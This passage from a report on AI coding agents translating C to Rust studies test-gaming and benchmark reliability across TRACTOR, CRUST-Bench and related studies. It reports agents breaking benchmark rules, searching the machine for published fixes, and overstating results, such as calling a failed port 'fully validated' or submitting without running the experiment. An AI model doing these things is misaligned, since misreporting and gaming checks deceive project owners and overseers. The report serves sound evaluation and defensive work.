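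Software can enforce some of these rules while the agent works. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which covers updating Python projects, has an editing tool that returns an error if the agent tries to change a file on a list of test files. This is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

An owner can add a model-based audit, like the one in SWE Refactor Bench, for code that passes every mechanical check. In that audit, the model had to cite evidence for each failure, and Hong and colleagues took the majority of three independent verdicts. Two outside researchers judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. This kind of audit can help decide which translations a person should read, but some honest work will fail it.

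### Rates on other programming tasks

Published rates of test-gaming vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Cai and colleagues report one of the highest rates. Their seven agents produced 102 results that reached the target figure, and two judging models rejected 56 of them. The researchers checked many of the rejections by hand and found them correct.

But 21 of those 56 broke a rule specific to the benchmark. After a failed first attempt, an agent could change only the script that starts the program, and in these cases the script rebuilt code that was supposed to stay fixed. The agents disobeyed an instruction but may still have done real work. Without those 21, the judges still rejected 35 of 81 results (43%).

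Cai and colleagues used one judge to check whether the figure came from the right experiment and another to look for cheating, which roughly separates mistakes from shortcuts. Claude Opus 5 reached the target on 19 of 20 projects. The judges accepted 16 of those and rejected three, none for cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the target on 15 projects, but one failed the correctness check and five failed the cheating check. Opus usually ran the full experiment and compared its result with the published one before submitting, which took more time and money.

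Cai and colleagues also found false reports. On one project, Muse Spark 1.3 ran the full experiment and got a score far below the published one, yet called its port "fully validated". On another, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the full experiment would take a few hours and submitted its work without running the experiment.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) measured whether models tried to find existing answers to 20 problems from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the LLVM compiler project. Gui removed later versions of the code and blocked the internet, so the models could look for an answer but not find one. Nearly all of them searched the project's history or the rest of the machine for the published fix, but Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, did not.

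On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded suspicious searches by two MiniMax models on nine tasks each, and by Kimi K2.7 on one. Gui accepts that Kimi's search has a legitimate explanation, because the task was a build problem where looking through installed packages is part of the job. Some of the other searches may also have been legitimate, since engineers often look through installed software for honest reasons, so the counts are best read as upper limits.

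Difficulty seems to lead agents to take shortcuts. No model searched for the answer when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, but more models tended to search on harder tasks. Cai and colleagues also noticed that agents explored the machine when they were stuck. Reboot's translator took its shortcut on the largest of the six interpreters, in the version of the task that wasn't broken into steps.

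Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew with program size. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only part of the variation. They call it the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they examined. Agents more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't use columns from joined tables. By Zhao's definition, Reboot's translations also have a gap of 8 to 38 points, and it would be wrong to treat all of it as cheating.

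Internet access makes cheating easier. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. When models had open internet access, they often cheated despite instructions not to, and detection was unreliable, so the benchmark blocks access by default. The task's rules, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), also disqualify any solution that wraps the original program.

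Translation agents face the same temptation, because some C programs already have a Rust version online. An agent asked to translate `sort` could copy the uutils version. The program's owner might be glad to have it, but a test score would then measure the uutils developers' work, not the agent's.

### Whether translation is a good model of agent honesty

Translation is useful for studying honesty because false claims are easy to expose. If an agent reports that all 187 tests pass, anyone can rerun them in minutes. Researchers can therefore count false reports across many models without guessing what the agent intended. The tasks are also long and hard enough to create the pressure under which agents seem to take shortcuts.

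The main objection is that most work has no oracle to check it against. Only a published score made it clear that Muse Spark's claim of "fully validated" was false, and the same claim about a new experiment might have gone unchallenged.

Agents may also behave differently when the checks are obvious. An agent that expects someone to rerun the tests has little to gain from lying about the results, so a low rate of false reports in translation might show only that the checks were obvious. However, Gui argues that models learn to look for answers during training, in environments where passing tests earns a reward and the answer is sometimes accessible. If so, tasks with tests might lead to more gaming than tasks without them. Gui didn't examine how any of the models were trained, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

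There is a little evidence on whether agents behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and kept looking for the fix anyway. A single run can't show what the model would have done in ordinary work.

Translation could help answer the question directly, because the owner can hide the oracle. An evaluator could give the same agent the same C program twice, once saying that someone will rerun every test and once without mentioning checks, then test both results in secret. If false reports were much more common without the announcement, low rates of false reports in openly checked work would be weak evidence about unchecked work.

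For now, the kinds of failure carry over to other tasks better than the rates do. Agents have removed tests, reused the original program and overstated their results in several settings, so it is reasonable to look for these failures elsewhere. A rate measured on one model and one task is a poor guide to another, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely on identical projects. Any project owner can lock the test files and have someone other than the agent run them, but removing the old program and comparing answers with it are possible only where an old program exists.

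## Reading benchmark scores and government trials

Few owners can try every translator on their own code, so most start from published scores. Two benchmarks let them compare recent systems on the same C programs. One comes from the US government's TRACTOR program, and the other, CRUST-Bench, comes from university researchers. A score on either can mislead anyone who doesn't know what the evaluators counted.

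### TRACTOR

DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR in July 2024 to automate most of the work of translating the world's old C code into Rust. Six teams began work in June 2025. Wallach, the program manager, says their approaches range from machine learning to programming-language research. Intel's IDEAS and the pair of tools that Galois is building both come from the program. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a third project, ForCLift, which combines language models with formal methods so that its translations can be verified.

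Okhravi and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory independently evaluate the teams on correctness, safety, performance and idiomatic quality, in roughly that order of importance. They release small C programs in sets called batteries, which get harder over time, and add larger "milestone" projects.

| Release | Contents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Battery 01 | Small programs without heap memory or threads | Basic C features, one or a few at a time |
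| Project 00 | A library for Perlin noise, used in computer graphics | Floating-point arithmetic and speed |
| Project 01 | The signature scheme SPHINCS+ | Exact output, and 128 build variants |
| Battery 02 | Programs that allocate memory, share it and call functions through pointers | Deciding who owns what |
| Project 02 | A modified libgit2, about 100,000 lines | Everything in Battery 02 at once, at scale |

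Each battery mixes purpose-written programs with code taken from real projects, such as a JSON parser and image decoders. Battery 02 also includes a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers deliberately hide what their code really does. A translator that guesses what such code is for will probably get it wrong.

The teams received some of the programs six months before an evaluation and never saw the rest. This lets the evaluators tell whether a translator works only on programs its developers have studied.

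### Grading Rust style

The evaluators begin with automatic measures, including warnings from the Rust compiler and from Clippy, which flags unidiomatic code. A translator can silence a Clippy warning with an `#[allow(...)]` line, and the automatic score doesn't distinguish justified uses from unjustified ones. In one justified case, a translation wrote out the digits of π instead of using Rust's built-in constant because the output had to match the C byte for byte, and a comment explained this. Other translations silenced warnings across the whole project, which lowers the count without improving the code.

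People therefore also read the code and grade it from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. A 1 means a reviewer would reject the code outright, and a 5 means it could serve as a teaching example.

| Dimension | Typical of level 1 | Typical of level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project structure | One large file, with no real tests | A template for similar projects |
| Ownership | Copies data everywhere to satisfy the compiler | A design that shares little data |
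| Errors and unsafe code | Panics in normal use; unexplained unsafe code | No unsafe code, or documentation fit for an audit |
| Types | Unexplained numbers and C-style flags | An interface that is almost impossible to misuse |
| Control flow | C loops rewritten in Rust | Every construct a deliberate choice |
| Naming and documentation | Unusable without reading the source | Documentation that teaches the library |

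Serious Clippy findings cap the grade for errors and unsafe code at 2. Okhravi and colleagues recommend that graders read the C first and agree on how a skilled Rust programmer would translate it. They then grade separately, give evidence for each grade and discuss large disagreements. This should make the grades more consistent, but a final average doesn't show how much their grades differed before the discussion.

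### The libgit2 trial

After the first evaluation, which used small programs written for the test, Wallach thought it too early to call any team a winner or a loser. The trial on libgit2 separated the teams much more clearly. According to Schesch and Ernst, the evaluators reported that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct". That team's translator, ACTOR, also received the highest grade for style.

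This is stronger evidence than most scores because the evaluators chose the program and ran the translators themselves, so ACTOR's developers had less chance to tailor their prompts to that program. But the account comes from those developers, who don't say how many tests ACTOR passed, so "close to correct" could cover a wide range. It is worth checking the result against Lincoln Laboratory's own results page before relying on it.

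The other five results may also have differed more than the quotation suggests. For instance, the IDEAS translation of libgit2's example program needed only about eight hours of repairs before `git blame` worked, though Arvinte and Cornelius don't say whether this was their entry in the trial. The "one in six" figure doesn't distinguish a translation like that from one that nobody could repair.

Outside researchers have also used TRACTOR's programs. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that their system of agents passed 9 of the 13 programs they tested from among the hardest, which is within the range of the six teams' results. Thirteen programs are too few to rank the system precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true pass rate could be from about 40% to 90%.

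### CRUST-Bench

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 C projects from GitHub. The average project has 958 lines, and the largest has about 25,000. For each project, the researchers wrote a Rust interface by hand, consisting of safe data types and function signatures with empty bodies, and adapted the C tests to it.

One project stores keys and values in a B-tree. Its C search function takes raw pointers, while the Rust interface uses `Vec<u8>`, a growable list of bytes. The translator has to fill in the function bodies without changing the signatures. A project counts as solved only if the code fits the interface, compiles and passes every test.

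Scores have risen quickly. The table reports projects solved. Schesch and Ernst quote the figures for o3, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| System | Without feedback from the tests | With feedback from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, April 2025 | 15 of 100 in one attempt; 28 after fixing compiler errors | 37 of 100 |
| OpenAI o3 | 31 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 41 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
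| GPT-5 | 43 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 87 | 64 of 87 |
| ACTOR in Kiro | 56 of 87 | 82 of 87 |

Comparing these figures as percentages exaggerates the recent gains. ACTOR's 82 of 87 is 94%, against 70% for GPT-5. But Schesch and Ernst left out 13 projects with faulty tests, which the leaderboard probably counts as failures for every system. GPT-5 would have succeeded on at least 57 of the same 87 projects, and probably on 70 (80%). The leaderboard also allows only three rounds of repair, while ACTOR's agent can continue for as long as it needs.

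The scores in the middle column also differ in whether the model saw the tests. Khatry and colleagues put the text of the tests in the prompt even when they allowed only one attempt, so the model could read the expected answers, although it couldn't run the tests. ACTOR got its 56 without seeing the tests.

Small models remain far behind. Feng and colleagues report that their trained 7-billion-parameter model produced 27 projects that compiled and 5 that passed.

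Papers can also score the same benchmark by different rules. Farrukh and colleagues selected 24 CRUST-Bench projects, most of them over 1,000 lines. ORBIT passed 22 and C2Rust passed 5. In Schesch and Ernst's tests, C2Rust passed none of the 87 projects, because its unsafe output doesn't fit the safe interfaces. Khatry and colleagues left such tools out for the same reason. The ORBIT study must have scored C2Rust by a looser rule, so its results don't belong in the table above.

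*Repository-level Context Code Translation Benchmark Targeting Rust* (Ou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RustRepoTrans, a set of 375 tasks in which a model translates a single C, Java or Python function into Rust within a larger project. The model receives the original function, the Rust signature and the Rust code that the function depends on. The best model, Claude 3.5, solved 43.5% of the tasks, compared with 74.3% on older benchmarks of standalone functions. The models tested are now old, but the drop is a good reason to distrust scores from isolated functions.

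### One program counted 128 times

Schesch and Ernst report that ACTOR passed 325 of TRACTOR's 338 cases and C2Rust passed 204. But 128 of the 338 cases are variants of one program, SPHINCS+. The table separates these variants from the rest and includes ACTOR's runs in three agent frameworks.

| System | All 338 cases | SPHINCS+ (128) | Everything else (210) | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR in Kiro | 325 | 128 | 197 | 50% |
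| ACTOR in Claude Code | 319 | 116 | 203 | 53% |
| ACTOR in Codex | 244 | 44 | 200 | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 0 | 204 | 70% |

Without SPHINCS+, C2Rust moves from last place to first, and ACTOR in Kiro moves from first to last. But the differences among the 210 cases are small, and C2Rust's output contains more unsafe code.

C2Rust's 128 failures all occur because the C code declares a function called `randombytes` in two files with different return types. C2Rust copies both declarations, and the result compiles but behaves incorrectly. Fixing this fault might have let C2Rust pass up to 128 more cases.

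Counting SPHINCS+ as one project that must work in every variant is fairer. ACTOR in Kiro then passes 198 of 211 projects and C2Rust passes 204. But this total gives SPHINCS+ the same weight as each small program, even though it is the largest program in the set and the most like real software. An owner learns more from the separate findings that C2Rust is slightly more reliable on small programs and that only ACTOR could translate the one large program.

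### Tests or projects

Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 small TRACTOR projects. Without test feedback, the translations passed 99% of the tests, but only 73 projects (91%) passed all their tests. With GPT-5.4, the translations passed 87.8% of the tests, and 63 projects (79%) passed all their tests.

The same percentage of passed tests can mean different numbers of correct projects. If each of the 80 projects had ten tests, a 99% pass rate would mean eight failed tests. As many as 79 projects would be correct if all the failures were in one project, but only 72 if they were in eight different projects. The actual number of tests varies widely, and some projects have only one, so a large project can dominate the percentage while a small one hardly affects it.

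The project score has its own bias, because a project with more tests has more chances to fail. If each test had an independent 99% chance of passing, a project with one test would pass 99% of the time. A project with 76 tests, the CRUST-Bench average, would pass all of them with probability

0.99⁷⁶ ≈ 0.47.

One fault often breaks several tests, so real failures aren't independent and the effect is weaker in practice. Still, adding tests to a benchmark can lower its scores even if the translations haven't changed.

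SACTOR's results on 50 CRUST-Bench projects show that success rates can differ widely between functions and whole projects. Zhou and colleagues report that an average of 85% of each project's functions succeeded in the first, literal stage, but only 32 projects (64%) were complete.

An owner who wants a working library should look first at how many complete projects passed. The share of tests or functions that passed is more useful for estimating how much repair the other projects need.

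### Showing the translator the tests

When Schesch and Ernst gave ACTOR the CRUST-Bench tests, its score rose from 56 to 82 of 87 projects. For the 26 additional projects, they compared each failing test with the original C code. In 5 projects, the translation had a fault, which the tests helped the agent repair. In the other 21, the translation behaved like the C code, but the test required different behavior.

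One of the 21 is a library for configuration files. The C code prints a line break after each entry, and the C test accepts this because it compares only the start of the text. The Rust test requires an exact match with text that has no line break at the end. In another project, the C code adds numbers in 80-bit precision, while the Rust interface requires 64-bit numbers. The test's error tolerance is too small for a faithful 64-bit translation to pass.

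A translator can't infer either expectation from the C. The agent used the tests as a specification and followed them even where they differed from the original program. The program's owner may want that if the tests reflect the real requirements, but it doesn't show that the translation is more faithful.

If the 21 projects are classified correctly, a translator working from the C alone could have passed at most 66 projects. ACTOR passed 56 of those and GPT-5.4 passed 50. Comparing their scores out of 66 is more useful than comparing them out of 87, because it leaves out projects that neither could pass. Crediting ACTOR with all 21 and comparing its new total with another system's old one would be wrong, because the researchers investigated only ACTOR's failures this way.

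### Faulty and weak tests

The 13 projects that Schesch and Ernst left out had a more serious problem, because their tests required behaviour that safe Rust can't express, so no translation could pass. The researchers found these faults while investigating ACTOR's failures, and CRUST-Bench's developers have since acknowledged and fixed them. Counting the 21 above, 34 of the original 100 test suites had requirements that no translator could have met from the C alone.

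Khatry and colleagues implemented 20 of the projects themselves to check that their interfaces and tests worked. Implementing the other 80 might have exposed the impossible tests earlier, but each project would have taken much longer than the hour and a half they spent on its interface and tests.

A test that is too easy can go unnoticed for much longer than an impossible one, which every translation fails. Hassnain re-tested 149 of ACTOR's TRACTOR translations on generated inputs and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Fourteen of those 26 differ from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, C's `scanf` accepts " 12" with a space in front, while Rust's usual `parse` function rejects it. A text file with aligned columns may contain thousands of such numbers. Nine other translations crash on text that isn't valid UTF-8 or when part of the input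 is missing.

These 26 translations show that "correct" in a benchmark table means correct on that benchmark's inputs. The original scores still have some use, since most of the faults appear only on unusual input. Hassnain's harness caught at least 42% of the bugs planted in ACTOR's translations, so more defects probably remain.

Compiling and passing tests sometimes shows very little about a translation. Farrukh and colleagues also tried a coding agent without ORBIT's workflow. Its output compiled and passed its tests, but it covered only 64% of the functions and 3% of the test cases. The agent had to translate the tests too, and the tests it left out could not reveal errors.

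Hassnain found a similar problem in the bounded checks recorded for VERT, the tool that uses a model checker to compare translations. None of the 90 recorded passes had reached the line that compares the two programs. The test of another system, RustMap, used its translation of the bzip2 compressor and ran a recovery tool on the compressor's output before decompressing it. Every compressed file began with 5,000 zero bytes, which ordinary bzip2 rejects, but the recovery tool skipped them.

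### Contamination, tuning and chance

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, which researchers call contamination. The risk is clearest in RustRepoTrans, because its tasks come from public projects that people had already rewritten in Rust, so the correct functions were online before the benchmark existed. CRUST-Bench's C projects were also public, and its interfaces and tests have been available since 2025. A newer model's high score could partly reflect memory. The best protection is to test models on programs that evaluators keep private until after the trial, like TRACTOR's hidden cases.

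Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark even when the model hasn't memorized it. Schesch and Ernst added a warning about renamed functions to ACTOR's prompt after an early SPHINCS+ translation used the wrong names. They added instructions on build options after another attempt supported only one of the program's hash functions and broke 127 variants. Both additions are reasonable advice for any C project. But because they were made in response to failures on SPHINCS+, the final SPHINCS+ score is weaker evidence of how ACTOR would do on a new program. This is one reason the libgit2 trial is stronger evidence.

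The software around a model also affects its score. On the 210 TRACTOR cases outside SPHINCS+, GPT-5.4 passed 154 with one query per program and 200 when ACTOR ran it in Codex. If a table lists only the model's name, readers can't tell which setup produced the score.

The same system can score differently from one run to the next. Schesch and Ernst attributed differences of 6 TRACTOR cases and 4 CRUST-Bench projects to chance when they compared prompts for ACTOR. A lead of four or five projects in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

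Whether a lead means anything also depends on which projects each system solved. ACTOR's 56 and GPT-5.4's 50 could come from either of these patterns:

| Solved only by ACTOR | Solved only by GPT-5.4 | Chance of so uneven a split between equal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 18% |

Projects that both systems solved, or that neither did, don't show which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each remaining project would be like a coin toss. The chance that six tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Fourteen tosses split 10 to 4, or more unevenly, much more often. The total scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each project to know which case they are looking at.

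### A checklist for a trustworthy score

Items 4 to 7 build on recommendations by Hassnain. A score deserves trust to the extent that its publishers:

1. name the version of the benchmark, and list every project they left out and why;
2. report complete projects as well as tests, and count variants of one program once;
3. state whether the translator could read the tests, run them or neither;
4. compare every output with the C program's on inputs that the translator never saw;
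5. confirm that each comparison actually ran, and give the number of tests behind each pass;
6. plant known faults in some translations and report how many the check catches;
7. release the exact translations they scored, with a result for each project;
8. repeat the whole run several times and give the range;
9. include a program that someone else chose after the prompts were final;
10. report unsafe code, cost and human help alongside correctness.

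No published score is likely to meet all ten. Hassnain's survey of 34 systems found none with both reported results on unseen inputs and a test of its own check on translations known to be wrong. An owner can fill some of the gaps by running a trial on one of their own libraries, using tests that have never been public. By Schesch and Ernst's figures, running ACTOR on 5,000 lines would cost between $10 and $60, depending on the agent framework. Writing good hidden tests would cost far more.
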